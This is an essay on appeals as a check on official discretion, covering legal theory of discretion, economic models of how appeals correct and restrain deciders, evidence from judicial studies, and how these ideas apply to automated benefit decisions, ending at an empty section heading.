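# Appeals as a limit on discretion and a check on automated decisions

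## Discretion and the ways of limiting it

In an appeal, a person affected by a decision asks someone with the power to change it to look at it again. People appeal against court judgments, tax assessments, refused visas, stopped benefits, and decisions that software makes or influences. An appeal gives the person a remedy, and it also limits discretion, which is an official's authority to choose between outcomes where the rules do not settle the choice, or where nobody will reverse a wrong choice. Rules limit discretion in advance by setting out what the official must do, while appeals limit it afterwards because someone else may undo the decision. This second limit is harder to apply to software. A reviewer can ask an official why she refused a claim and test the answer, but some programs produce refusals without having reasons of that kind.

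Suppose a woman claims housing benefit under a scheme that requires a claimant who lives with a partner to count the partner's income as her own. An official refuses her claim because he has concluded that the man at her address is her partner, though she says the man is a lodger. The rule partly limits the official's discretion, since he cannot lawfully refuse her because he dislikes her manner or because the month's budget is running low. But the rule does not settle how to tell a partner from a lodger, and if the official knows that nobody will ever reopen the file, he can get even the clear parts of the rule wrong without facing any consequences. He is less free if she can appeal to someone with the power to overturn the refusal.

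### Discretion as the absence of a reviewer

In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished three senses of "discretion", which the law professor George Christie (1986) quotes and tests in *An Essay on Discretion*. In one weak sense, an official has discretion when he must use judgment because nobody could apply the standards mechanically, as when the housing official decides who counts as a partner. In another weak sense, an official has discretion when no other official can review and reverse his decision. In the strong sense, he has discretion on an issue when the authority's standards do not bind him on it at all. The housing official would have strong discretion if the scheme included a small hardship fund that he could spend on anyone.

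The sense of discretion that concerns final authority differs from the others and matters most for appeals. Dworkin illustrates it with a baseball umpire who decides whether the ball or the runner reached second base first. The question has a right answer and the rule is clear, so the umpire has discretion only because the head umpire has no power to substitute his own judgment. An official can therefore have discretion even under complete rules. Giving someone the power to reverse his decisions would remove this discretion, but writing more rules would not.

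Dworkin's larger target was the view that judges have strong discretion in hard cases, and his attack drew much criticism. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both his conclusion and the framework of rules and principles behind it. Reynolds (1975), in *Dworkin as Quixote*, objected that lawyers seldom use "discretion" in the strong sense. Reynolds cites a law dictionary in which judicial discretion generally may not be arbitrary, and abuse of it "creates appealable error". The role of appeals does not depend on who was right about hard cases, but the dictionary entry is relevant because it shows that lawyers' ordinary notion of discretion already includes the possibility of review.

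### A limited right to be wrong

In *Appellate Review of Trial Court Discretion*, a talk to federal appellate judges, Maurice Rosenberg (1975) described two kinds of discretion. Decision-liberating discretion exists when no rule of substantive law constrains the decision, as when a jury must choose between life imprisonment and death without any standards. Review-limiting discretion concerns the relation between a lower and a higher court. It gives a trial judge "a limited right to be wrong", meaning that the higher court lets some rulings stand even though it thinks they are mistaken. Rosenberg distinguished this from harmless error, where a mistake stands because it made no difference to the outcome.

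In an earlier article, he used an example from college football, which Christie retells. As time ran out in a 1961 game against Syracuse, the officials gave Notre Dame a second field goal attempt that the rules did not allow. The kick was good and Notre Dame won 17–15. Everyone agreed that the officials had got it wrong, but the result stood.

Rosenberg gave letter grades to the degrees of a trial judge's right to be wrong. At Grade A, the higher court will practically never interfere. His example is a 1948 suit by an injured railway worker named Skidmore. The railway asked the trial judge to put five special verdicts to the jury, which are questions of fact that jurors answer one by one instead of just announcing who won. The judge refused, the jury awarded $30,000, and the railway appealed. All three appellate judges thought special verdicts were better, and one of them, Jerome Frank, wrote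 a scathing criticism of ordinary verdicts. But they upheld the refusal because the trial judge could refuse "for any reason or no reason whatever".

Grade B covers rulings, such as an order for a new trial, to which appellate courts usually defer, mostly because the trial judge saw things that a written record conveys badly. Rosenberg put a New York case at the bottom of the scale. A firm that watered down imported scotch on a boat in the harbour wanted a court to declare that it needed no distiller's licence, and the lower court declined to rule either way. The state's highest court conceded that the lower court had discretion to decline, but reversed because it found the reason for declining "untenable". Rosenberg objected that a reviewer who reverses on mere disagreement is treating the matter as a question of law, which leaves very little discretion.

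A reversal sometimes removes part of a trial judge's discretion permanently. During the midday recess in an Iowa car-injury trial, a juror asked the defendant, Lynch, whether he could see the county poor farm that Lynch ran. Lynch drove him there, showed him round and invited him to lunch. The jury found for Lynch. When the plaintiff learned of the outing and asked for a new trial, the judge had discretion to decide the request. He examined the facts carefully, concluded that the juror had not influenced the others, and let the verdict stand. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed him because a jury's impartiality must be above suspicion. Rosenberg pictured discretion as a pasture in which the trial judge grazes freely. The ruling fenced off one corner of it, because a trial judge can no longer uphold a verdict for a litigant who has had a juror to lunch, whatever the judge makes of the facts.

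Appellate review can also produce rules without a single reversal. One federal rule lets a court, "in its discretion," allow a jury trial to a party who asked for one too late. Appellate courts regularly upheld trial judges whichever way they ruled. But as they explained their decisions, they gradually identified reasons that formed a principle. Under that principle, judges should allow a late request if the party had a decent excuse and the opponent would not suffer from it, though the rule's text mentions neither condition.

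The text of procedural rules does not reliably show where discretion exists. Rosenberg found the word "discretion" only ten times in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, yet the courts of appeals had recognised discretion in at least forty procedural situations. How much discretion a trial judge has depends heavily on which decisions appellate judges are willing to let stand.

### Having to answer for a choice

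Christie imagines a cynic who sees no difference between Rosenberg's two kinds of discretion, because if nobody will overturn a wrong choice, the decider might as well have had authority to choose anything. Christie grants that the two kinds merge in borderline cases, but they are still open to different criticism. Critics can call any decision stupid or impractical, but they can call it wrong only if there was a correct answer. The housing claimant who has nowhere to appeal can still say, perhaps truthfully, that she had a right to the money.

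Christie then makes the bolder claim that accountability, rather than the existence of standards, determines where discretion belongs. For Dworkin, by contrast, discretion is "at home" where someone must in general make decisions subject to standards that a particular authority has set. Christie gives the example of a man who tells his friends for years that he will marry only a beautiful, intelligent and rich woman, and then marries someone who meets none of his conditions. His friends can fault him by his own criteria, but they cannot say that he abused his discretion, because he does not have to answer to them for whom he marries.

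Christie's bridegroom example proves less than he wants, because no authority set the bridegroom any standards, so Dworkin's test also excludes his decision to marry from discretion. Christie's stronger objection is that Dworkin first places discretion among decisions subject to standards and then defines its strong sense by the absence of standards. Dworkin's words "in general" still allow a reply, since an official can work under standards most of the time and still meet an issue they do not cover.

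Christie finds better support in peremptory challenges, which let American trial lawyers strike people from a jury without giving a reason. Traditionally, lawyers answered to nobody for these strikes. In 1965 the US Supreme Court refused to examine a prosecutor's use of them to keep Black people off a particular jury. California's supreme court broke with that approach in *People v. Wheeler* (1978), reasoning that lawyers may need to have a reason for a strike even if they need not state it. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the US Supreme Court required a prosecutor to offer a neutral explanation once the defence had raised an inference of racial exclusion. Lawyers had long had the power to strike jurors, but claims that they abused it gained legal force only when courts made them answer for it.

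Accountability in Christie's sense can be weak, however. He counts a judge as accountable for declaring a mistrial, which ends a jury trial before a verdict, even though no appellate court can bring the jury back once it has gone home. The judge may be criticized but still has the right to be wrong. An appeal limits discretion only if the person who hears it can change the result, and Christie observes that review tends to follow where accountability is combined with effective power.

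### Confining, structuring and checking

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis proposed abolishing the discretionary power that government does not need and confining, structuring and checking the rest. He wanted the optimum degree of each control for each power, not the maximum. Reiss (1970), in a review of the book, writes that rules confine discretion, openness structures it, and supervision and review check it. Koch (1977), in *Confining and Controlling Administrative Discretion within the Seventh Circuit*, lists what openness involves, including published plans and policy statements and open findings, reasons and precedents, along with fair informal procedure.

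In the housing office, a regulation that defines "partner" would confine the official's discretion. Published guidance and written reasons would structure it. A second officer who reviews the refusal would check it, as would an appeal. In ordinary supervision, a supervisor chooses which files to review and sees what is in them, whereas an appeal starts with the claimant, who knows things about her lodger that the file may not contain.

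Davis was fond of rules and admired the federal tax regulations, which filled more than four thousand double-column pages, as a body of law. Reiss, a sociologist, argued that more administrative detail brings more administrative discretion, and that rules can cause injustice just as their absence can. He also noted that Davis had almost no before-and-after evidence that any of the proposed controls made decisions more just. That criticism is fair, though Reiss had no such evidence for his guess that openness matters most of the three.

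Confining discretion still leaves some of it in place, for two reasons that do not depend on measurements. One is that people must apply the rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose argument Reynolds summarises, held that a "penumbra of uncertainty" surrounds every legal rule and concept, so nobody can simply deduce the answer to each case. A longer definition of "partner" would still leave doubtful cases, though different ones, such as a lodger who cooks for the household or a couple who keep separate bedrooms.

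The other reason is that someone has to decide whether to enforce a rule. Remington (1969), in another review of Davis's book, describes policing in Madison, Wisconsin. In 1961 the police chief explained that his officers enforced the curfew for under-17s only when they had reason to believe that a young person had no legitimate business on the street. A local newspaper called this the road to anarchy. When the city council later closed the parks after 10 p.m., the chief asked whether he should enforce the ordinance literally, and council members told him to use "common sense". In the spring of 1969 officers blocked off a street so that students could hold a dance. Some weeks afterwards they tried to prevent a dance on another street, citing a city ordinance that did not specify which dances to stop, and a three-day riot followed. Officials said the earlier dance had been tolerated because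 of a shortage of officers, but the students did not believe them.

Davis did not expect courts to close this gap. Remington quotes his view that the need for improvement is greatest where formal hearings and judicial review are "mostly irrelevant", such as in the police, welfare agencies and parole boards. Havighurst (1972) agreed, in his *Foreword* to a symposium on Davis's ideas, that law imposed from outside an agency cannot right every wrong. But their doubts are more about courts than about review itself. Remington reads Davis as saying that people should be able to challenge decisions and get effective review, by careful administrators if judges are not available.

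### Appeal and its neighbours

The housing claim helps to distinguish several terms that people use loosely. An appeal is the claimant's request that someone with power over the refusal look at it again, whoever hears it. Internal review is a second look by a more senior officer in the same authority. In judicial review, a court asks whether the authority acted lawfully, and it often sends an unlawful refusal back for a new decision instead of awarding the benefit itself. Contestation is a broader term for any challenge to a past decision as wrong, whether by appeal, complaint or lawsuit.

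Internal and external reviewers have opposite weaknesses. *Controlling Discretionary Power in Prison Organizations*, a law review article on a model act for prisons, makes superior officers the main reviewers because they are close to the decisions and can review them daily. It adds courts and other outsiders because superiors have working relationships to protect, which may make them less impartial.

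*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a US Supreme Court case that Koch discusses, shows how much the form and timing of review can matter. A state had been stopping people's public assistance without first giving them an evidentiary hearing. After recipients sued, it introduced a conference with a caseworker, a statement of reasons and a right to review by higher officials, but it still offered an evidentiary hearing only after payments had ended. The Court did not think the internal review was enough for people who depended on the money to live, and held that they must have the evidentiary hearing before payments stop.

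In an audit, by contrast, an examiner takes a batch of decisions, whether or not anyone has complained, and looks for errors or patterns. She might find that the office treats nearly every male lodger as a partner. This could lead to better decisions, but an individual claimant won't get her money unless someone reopens her case.

In machine learning research, "recourse" means advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time. The office might tell the claimant to have her lodger sign a tenancy agreement and apply again. Such advice can help someone the office rightly refused. But it treats the refusal as correct, so it does not restore the months of benefit that a wrongly refused claimant has already lost.

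### Coded systems and learned systems

Early in this debate, Davis (quoted by Reiss) praised the US Social Security Administration because the answers to old-age and survivors' claims were so settled that "computers do most of the work", and only a tiny share remained in dispute. He was referring to claims for which people had already worked out the rules.

A coded system applies rules that people wrote out. In 1986 Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, a set of formal statements from which a computer can derive conclusions. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) cites it as earlier work in the field. To code the housing scheme, a programmer must turn "partner" into something a computer can test. She could write that two adults who share an address and a bank account are partners, and so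 exercise the official's judgment once for every future claimant. Or she could put a yes-or-no box on the screen and leave the judgment to whoever fills it in. Either way, a reviewer can find the relevant line and check whether it follows the law.

A learned system has no such line. Its builders collect past claims, with details of each and its recorded outcome, such as whether investigators concluded that the claimant had an undeclared partner. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers in a large formula until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The formula gives each new claim a score, and the office refuses or investigates the claim if the score passes some threshold. Nobody has written down what makes a man a partner. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) explains that such classifiers work by correlation, not causation. If claimants with high electricity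 bills had undeclared partners more often in the old files, a high bill may count against a woman whose bill is high only because her flat is draughty.

When decisions are automated, people still choose which old files to use, which details to include, which outcome to predict and where to set the threshold, but they make these choices earlier and further from the claimant. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) argues for treating an automated decision as a process that begins well before the decision, as administrative law does with human ones. Officials must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and the paper applies that duty to training a model as well as to using it. On this view, someone who includes electricity bills in a model's data must ask whether they are relevant, just as an official who took them into account would.

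The people who label training examples also have discretion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) studied human and automated annotators whose judgments are used to train language models according to a list of principles. The principles often conflicted or favoured neither side, so the annotator had to choose. Even where the principles agreed, human annotators often went against them. The human and automated annotators also weighed the principles differently, which is some evidence that training does not simply pass a person's judgment on to the machine. The experiments did not involve benefit claims, and results may differ for housing office files. But an office that trains a system on its old decisions also relies on choices that the rules did not settle, made by officials who may have left years ago.

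Whether the software itself has discretion depends on the sense of the word. A learned system sorts cases that the written rules leave open, where an official would have used judgment, and a coded system does the same wherever its programmer had to settle a doubtful point. Neither has discretion on Christie's test, because a program is not accountable to anyone. The authority that runs it is accountable, and so, less directly, are the people who built and configured it. Rosenberg's review-limiting kind of discretion applies to software most easily. If caseworkers may not overrule the program's refusals, or may but never do, and the claimant has no other way to challenge them, the program's mistakes stand however clear its code is, just as the umpire's mistakes at second base stand even though the rule about the runner and the ball is clear.

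## How the prospect of appeal restrains a decider

Appeals can reduce wrong decisions by correcting them afterwards, or by making deciders more careful because they expect an appeal. Correction works even if the decider does not care what happens on appeal, but restraint works only if the decider does care. Economists have modelled both effects, mostly with judges in mind, and the difference matters when software makes the decision.

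### Why the losing party picks the cases

A housing office could reduce wrong refusals by spending more on every claim, for example by sending an investigator to every home. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that appeals may reduce errors at lower cost. Losing parties have information about whether the decision was wrong, so if they choose which cases to appeal, the higher tribunal has to hear only some of them. A housing claimant knows whether the man at her address is her partner or her lodger, while the office would have to pay someone to find out. This also explains why the loser starts an appeal rather than the tribunal, which does not know which cases to reopen.

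The sorting works only if an appeal is worth its cost to people who were wronged and not to anyone else. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (1996) gives the condition as Rc > c > Rn, where Rc is the expected return from appealing a wrong decision, Rn is the expected return from appealing a correct one, and c is the cost of appealing. Suppose the benefit is worth 1,000, and a tribunal would find for 80% of wrongly refused claimants and 20% of rightly refused ones. The expected returns are then 800 and 200, so at a cost of 400 only the wrongly refused would appeal. If appealing cost only 100, everyone would appeal, but adding a fee of 300 would deter the rightly refused. If it cost 900, nobody would appeal unless there were a subsidy, and one of 500 would lead only the wrongly refused to appeal.

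A fee can separate strong appeals from weak ones only if the tribunal can tell them apart well enough that strong ones win more often. Claimants must also have similar means, since a fee that discourages a weak appeal from a well-off claimant may also stop a strong appeal from someone with no money.

In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1995), Schwartz objected that the judges in this model behave like automatons. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge who understands this should reverse every time without reading the file, because the appeal itself is proof of an error. But then claimants who had been rightly refused would appeal too, since they would be sure to win, and appeals would no longer separate wrong decisions from right ones. Schwartz also thought the model overstated the value of appeals, because it lets losing parties choose whether to appeal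 but takes the cases that reach trial as given. It therefore leaves out improvements to trials that might come from influencing which cases reach them.

Shavell had already proposed that procedural rules should forbid judges to draw an inference from the bringing of an appeal. Schwartz replied that such a rule is not "subgame perfect", meaning that a judge would have a reason to break it when the case came before her. Shavell answered that, according to the teachers of civil procedure he consulted, a judge who cited the appeal itself as a reason for her judgment would be acting in an unseemly way, and perhaps committing a reversible error. This is a good answer about what judges may write in their opinions, but the fact of an appeal could still influence a judge who didn't mention it.

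The sorting can survive even when judges infer from an appeal that the appellant was wronged. *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Cameron and Kornhauser 2005) describes a model in which both parties know who should have won. The appeals judge sometimes discovers the truth, and when she does not, she reverses on the assumption that only a wronged party would have appealed. A party who rightly lost would therefore win on appeal only if she failed to discover the truth. Appealing is not worth the cost to that party if her chance of discovering it is above 1 − c/d, where c is the cost of an appeal and d is the amount at stake. If an appeal costs 100 and the dispute is over 1,000, she must discover the truth more than 90% of the time. Below that level, some people with bad cases appeal as well. Daughety and Reinganum (2000) also model an appeals court that learns from the decision to appeal,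 and appellants who take this into account.

In practice, some people seem to appeal decisions that were correct. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2009) wrote that the United States has hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three quarters of them fail. Some of the losing appellants may have been right, since appellate courts knowingly let some mistakes stand, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were. Appeals can still direct a tribunal's time well if errors are more common among appealed cases than among the rest.

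### Deviating by less than the cost of an appeal

A later model, in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006), explains how the possibility of an appeal can change a decision even when nobody appeals. It assumes that the decider wants an outcome other than the correct one and can predict exactly when the loser will appeal.

Suppose a claimant should receive 1,000 in housing benefit, but the official would prefer to pay her 600. An appeal would cost her 100 and would certainly get her the full amount. If he pays 600, she will appeal, because she would spend 100 to gain 400. If he pays 900, she would gain nothing after costs, so he pays 900 and she does not appeal. He can underpay her by up to 100 without prompting an appeal, so an official who wanted to pay 950 could still do so. In this example, the right to appeal raises the payment from 600 to 900 without being used,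 so an absence of appeals doesn't show that the right has no effect.

If appeals succeed only half the time, the official can underpay by twice as much, up to 200, without provoking an appeal. An appeal over a shortfall of 200 has an expected return of 100, which only just covers its cost. More generally, if a failed appeal leaves the first decision in place and claimants care only about the average return, the largest shortfall that won't provoke an appeal is the cost of an appeal divided by its chance of success. At a 10% chance of success, he could refuse the whole 1,000.

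In the simple model, a penalty for being reversed makes no difference, because the official never makes a decision that would be appealed. Real officials cannot predict appeals so well, so Shavell also considers a decider who knows only how appeal costs vary among the people he deals with. Any deviation from the correct decision then carries some risk of appeal, so he always moves part of the way towards it, and further if the penalty for reversal is heavier. But some appeals now happen, and their costs may outweigh the improvement in decisions.

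The restraint also weakens if the higher court can decline to hear appeals. In one of Shavell's numerical examples, the correct decision is 10 and the judge would prefer 2. The judge chooses 8 when the court must hear every appeal, but 6.54 when it may turn away appeals whose social cost is greater than their benefit. Each refusal saves money in the case at hand, but a judge who expects such refusals can depart further from the correct decision without being reversed. A higher court can also make reversal much less expensive by reversing summarily, without full briefing and argument. In *Reviewing Fast or Slow*, Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni (2025) model a court with this power and find that it can make lower courts more compliant but can also distort their decisions.

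The obvious alternative to appeals is to check decisions at random. Suppose an official gains 100 from each deviation and inspectors look at one decision in ten. He keeps the gain nine times out of ten, which is worth 90 on average, so the sanction when he is caught must be at least 900 to deter him. The inspectors must also keep working even if every official behaves perfectly. Appeals have an advantage because the claimant has seen the decision and can react to how bad it is. Shavell describes this as monitoring from below by an informed party.

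Either side can appeal an ordinary lawsuit, but a benefit claim usually has only one potential appellant, the claimant. Shavell gives US Social Security claims as an example. In these cases the right to appeal restrains only decisions that are too harsh, and an official who wants to avoid trouble may become too generous. A housing official who pays a friend 1,400 instead of 1,000 doesn't have to worry about an appeal, because the friend has no reason to bring one. Random checks can find mistakes like this that nobody wants to appeal.

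The reviewer's reasons for examining a decision also affect what the decider fears. *Judicial Auditing* (Spitzer and Talley 2000) distinguishes review for imprecision from review for ideological bias. A reviewer who thinks the first decider makes honest mistakes tends to reverse decisions evenhandedly. A reviewer who suspects bias first looks at which side the decision favored. If she thinks a housing official is hostile to claimants, she will examine his refusals closely and accept his awards, since even a hostile official thought those claims were good. Where only claimants can appeal, she sees only refusals, so evenhanded review would require another source of cases.

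### When deciders rely on the correction

If a tribunal will catch the mistakes, an official may feel less need to avoid them. In *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014) model a judge who dislikes harming people by mistake and also dislikes being reversed. Without appeals, he feels the full discomfort of every error. A higher court corrects some of his errors, which spares him that discomfort but embarrasses him.

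Suppose a judge gives the harm from an error a weight of 100, and the higher court corrects 80% of errors. If he gives the embarrassment of a reversal a weight of 40, the expected weight of an error falls from 100 to 52, with 20 from the harm that remains and 32 from embarrassment, so he has less reason to be careful than he had before. If he gives a reversal a weight of 150, the total rises to 140 and he has more reason to be careful. In this part of the model, appeals make conscientious judges less careful and vain ones more careful. Chopard and colleagues also include the effect of judicial errors on crime, so the overall result can be either more care or less.

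Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, compare the judge to someone texting a lunch order for colleagues on a phone with a new auto-correct function, who may type more carelessly unless careful typing also helps the auto-correct. They argue that the 2014 result depends on two restrictive assumptions, that nobody appeals against a correct decision and that the accuracy of the appeals court does not depend on the trial judge's work. If judges also have to worry about wrongful reversals, conscientious judges have another reason to work carefully. And if careful work at trial improves the appeals court's accuracy at least as much as it improves the trial judge's, every judge in the model works harder when appeals exist.

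The housing office could fit either description. If the tribunal relies mainly on the official's interview notes, a careful interview improves both his decision and the tribunal's, but if the tribunal starts again, he can leave the work to it. Feess and Sarel expect the same contrast between common-law appeals courts, which rely on facts gathered by trial courts, and civil-law ones, which reconsider the whole case. They later tested their model in a laboratory experiment, published in *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (2018). The results supported the idea that judges put in more effort when their reputation is at stake, when the appeals court's accuracy depends on that effort, and when they care about correct outcomes.

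Fear of reversal can also distort decisions without reducing effort. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, models a trial judge who has no preference between the parties but strongly dislikes being reversed. The losing party must find an error that the appeals court will recognise, and a party with more resources can search harder. The judge therefore leans towards the richer party, whose appeal is more likely to get her reversed. A housing official could similarly give the benefit of the doubt to claimants who arrive with an adviser.

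### Whether judges respond in practice

Researchers have no comparison group of otherwise identical judges whose decisions nobody can appeal, so they look at what happens when review becomes stricter or less likely. *Do Standards of Review Matter?* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2011) examines American federal sentencing, where guidelines recommend a range for each offence and judges sometimes depart from it. Appeals courts reviewed these departures strictly in some periods and deferentially in others. If strict review restrains judges, sentences should depend less on which judge imposes them when it applies.

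Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more lenient than Republican appointees under deferential review, but the gap was significantly narrower under strict review. Judges appointed before the sentencing guidelines existed departed from them more often and gave shorter sentences than later appointees, and the standard of review had no significant effect on this difference. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review restrains judges less if they have little respect for the rules they are supposed to apply.

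Judges may also choose the kind of ruling that will survive review. A sentencing judge can reach a preferred sentence through findings of fact or legal rulings. In *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines*, Schanzenbach and Tiller predicted that judges would use law-based departures more often when the appeals court above them shared their party's ideology. They tested the prediction on data from the US Sentencing Commission. Hübert cites their work as evidence that trial judges try to avoid reversal.

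A German study comes closest to measuring how much care judges take. Berlemann and Christmann (2016), in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, examined case records from one trial court and found that easily observable features of a case predicted whether someone would appeal. After controlling for case complexity, they found that judges put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely. This fits the idea that appeals restrain deciders, but it also means people who seem unlikely to appeal may get a less careful first decision.

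Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *The Hierarchy of Justice*, Songer, Segal and Cameron found that US appeals courts closely followed changes in the Supreme Court's policy on police searches, although the judges' own ideologies had a strong separate effect. Judges might follow a higher court because they fear reversal, or because they think it is their job. Feess and Sarel report mixed findings in their review of earlier work. Some researchers think that reversals damage judges' reputations too little to change their behaviour, at least in the middle tier of courts, and others stress how hard it is for judges to predict an appeal. Studies of judges' effort also rely on rough proxies, such as how often other courts cite a decision.

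On balance, the sentencing and German results make it likely that the prospect of review changes what at least some judges do. They are weak evidence of how strongly it would restrain a benefits official, because a reversal can deter only someone who hears about it. Judges usually find out when a higher court has reversed them, but a caseworker may never learn what happened to a refusal.

### Restraining the operator of a learned system

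Appeals can correct a learned system's mistakes in much the same way as an official's. If a program wrongly treats a lodger as a partner, the claimant knows the truth, and a tribunal can still award her the money. But the prospect of appeal does not restrain the program, because it has no career or reputation. Even after a thousand reversals, it will decide the next similar case the same way unless someone retrains it or changes the threshold.

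The prospect of appeal must therefore act on the operator, meaning the authority or company that uses the system and answers for its decisions. Shavell gives some support for extending his argument this way, suggesting that something like an appeal could restrain any agent whose principal cannot easily see what it is doing. This requires a third person who is well placed to observe the agent, can report credibly to the principal, and has a motive to do so. In the housing scheme, the agent is the office, the principal is the public that set the scheme's rules, and the third person is the claimant. She has a motive and knows who her lodger is. She may find it harder to report credibly on a score she has never seen, and Shavell warns that one of the conditions will often fail.

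Even a credible report restrains the operator only if wrong decisions cost it something. Suppose each wrong refusal saves the operator 500, handling an appeal costs it 200, and 80% of appeals against wrong refusals succeed, after which it must pay the 500. Each such appeal then costs it 600 on average (200 plus 80% of 500). If half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, each wrong refusal costs the operator an average of 300 in appeals and still leaves it 200 better off. Wrong refusals remain profitable until about 83% of them (500/600) lead to an appeal.

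A penalty for each reversal lowers the share of wrong refusals that people must appeal for the decider to break even. That share is the saving divided by the expected cost of an appeal, which now includes 80% of the penalty.

| Penalty per reversal | Expected cost of an appeal against a wrong refusal | Share appealed at which wrong refusals stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 83% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
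| 1,000 | 1,400 | 36% |
| 5,500 | 5,000 | 10% |

The penalty matters here because the operator makes thousands of decisions and expects some appeals whatever it does. The penalty made no difference in Shavell's simple model, but this situation resembles his version with uncertain appeals.

Breaking even is also not enough to make the operator fix anything. Without a penalty, it would lose only 100 on each wrong refusal even if every one were appealed, so it would not pay 150 for the extra testing or human checking needed to prevent one. With a penalty of 1,000 and half of the wrongly refused claimants appealing, it would lose 200 on each, so the same checks would be worth paying for. An operator that cares about claimants might pay for checks that cost more than they save. But it might also test its system less thoroughly because it trusts appeals to catch the errors, as the conscientious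 judge did in Chopard and colleagues' model.

A penalty can also encourage the wrong response, because the operator can save money by receiving fewer appeals as well as by making fewer mistakes. Without a penalty, a ten-point fall in the appeal rate saves it 60 for every wrong refusal. With a penalty of 5,500, the same fall saves it 500. It might then be cheaper to deter appeals with a confusing refusal letter than to improve the model. If the operator's own staff hear the appeals, they may also become reluctant to reverse refusals. Suppose a penalty of 500 led them to uphold only 40% of the appeals against wrong refusals, instead of 80%. The expected cost of an appeal would fall back to 600, and the break-even point would return to 83%, its level without the penalty. The operator might also start to approve doubtful claims. Nobody appeals against an overpayment, so someone would have to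 check approvals separately.

These figures treat wrongly refused claimants as one group, but an operator with records of past appeals may be able to predict who will appeal. The German researchers could do so from easily observable features of a case. If an office fits its system to reduce total costs, including those of appeals, the system could become harsher towards people who rarely complain without anyone intending it. Suppose half of the wrongly refused claimants belong to a group in which 90% appeal, and the other half to a group in which 30% do. Without a penalty, the operator loses 40 on each wrong refusal in the first group and gains 320 on each in the second. A penalty of about 290 would remove the profit at the average appeal rate of 60%, but the operator would still gain about 250 from each wrong refusal in the second group. Removing that gain too would take a penalty of about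 1,330.

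## Deciding which automated decisions can be appealed

The prospect of appeal restrains an operator only if people can appeal its decisions, so lawmakers have to choose which automated decisions to cover. Few people want a hearing every time a spam filter misplaces a message, but most would want a way to object if a program stopped their rent money. Lawmakers also have to decide who must hear an appeal and what happens to the person while she waits. American courts faced much the same questions in the 1970s about decisions made by welfare caseworkers.

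### How much procedure a decision deserves

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court found inadequate an internal review that let welfare recipients answer in writing but not appear before the official who decided. The Court thought written answers were unrealistic for people who often wrote poorly and could not afford help. It required notice with reasons, a chance to give evidence in person and question hostile witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the decision under review, and had to explain the result based on the evidence at the hearing.

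All of this had to happen before payments stopped. Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because he thought that governments unable to stop payments quickly would investigate new applicants exhaustively before paying them anything.

Six years later the Court declined to extend this protection to disability benefits. George Eldridge had been receiving them since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctors, told him that it thought his disability had ended, and invited him to reply in writing. He disagreed, and the agency stopped the payments. He could have had a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he sued for one beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

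- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much extra procedure would probably reduce the risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra procedure.

The Court thought Eldridge's interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and he might qualify for other help. It also thought the risk of error was lower, because a medical assessment is more "sharply focused and easily documented" than a typical welfare decision. Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed.

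Suppose a learned system stops a woman's housing benefit because her score suggests that her lodger is her partner. Her interest resembles the one in *Goldberg*, since she needs the money for rent. Her case also depends on who is telling the truth about her household, which a doctor's report cannot settle. The Court in *Mathews* was reassured that recipients could see the agency's file and its tentative reasons, but a claimant who sees only a score has much less to respond to.

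To assess the other two factors, the office needs numbers that it may not have. Suppose the system stops 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and that telephoning each claimant first would prevent 60 of the wrongful stops. The calls cost 30 each, or 30,000 altogether. They also delay every stop by a week, so the office pays an extra 100 to each of the 900 people who are no longer entitled, and it can't recover that 90,000. The two costs add up to 120,000, or 2,000 for each wrongful stop prevented. The calls are worth making if a wrongful stop does more harm than that on average, which is plausible if some of the claimants are evicted before an appeal restores their money.

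The office could also phone only the people whose scores are close to the threshold. If there are 300 of them, including 50 of the wrongly stopped, and the calls work equally well, they would prevent 30 wrongful stops at a cost of 34,000, or about 1,130 each. But the other 50 wrongly stopped claimants, whose scores are furthest on the wrong side of the threshold, would get no call.

This calculation shows a weakness in applying the *Mathews* test to learned systems. The Court said that procedure should depend on the risk of error in cases generally, not in the rare exceptions. A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about most of the people in a small group, such as women who let rooms to male relatives. If the office measures only average accuracy, it will conclude that nobody needs a hearing.

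The test also leaves out many people. It comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds governments and protects people who already have an entitlement. The Supreme Court has never held that a first-time applicant for a benefit has the same protection as someone whose payments stop. A driver usually has no constitutional claim to a hearing when a private company closes their account.

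### A right to contest private decisions

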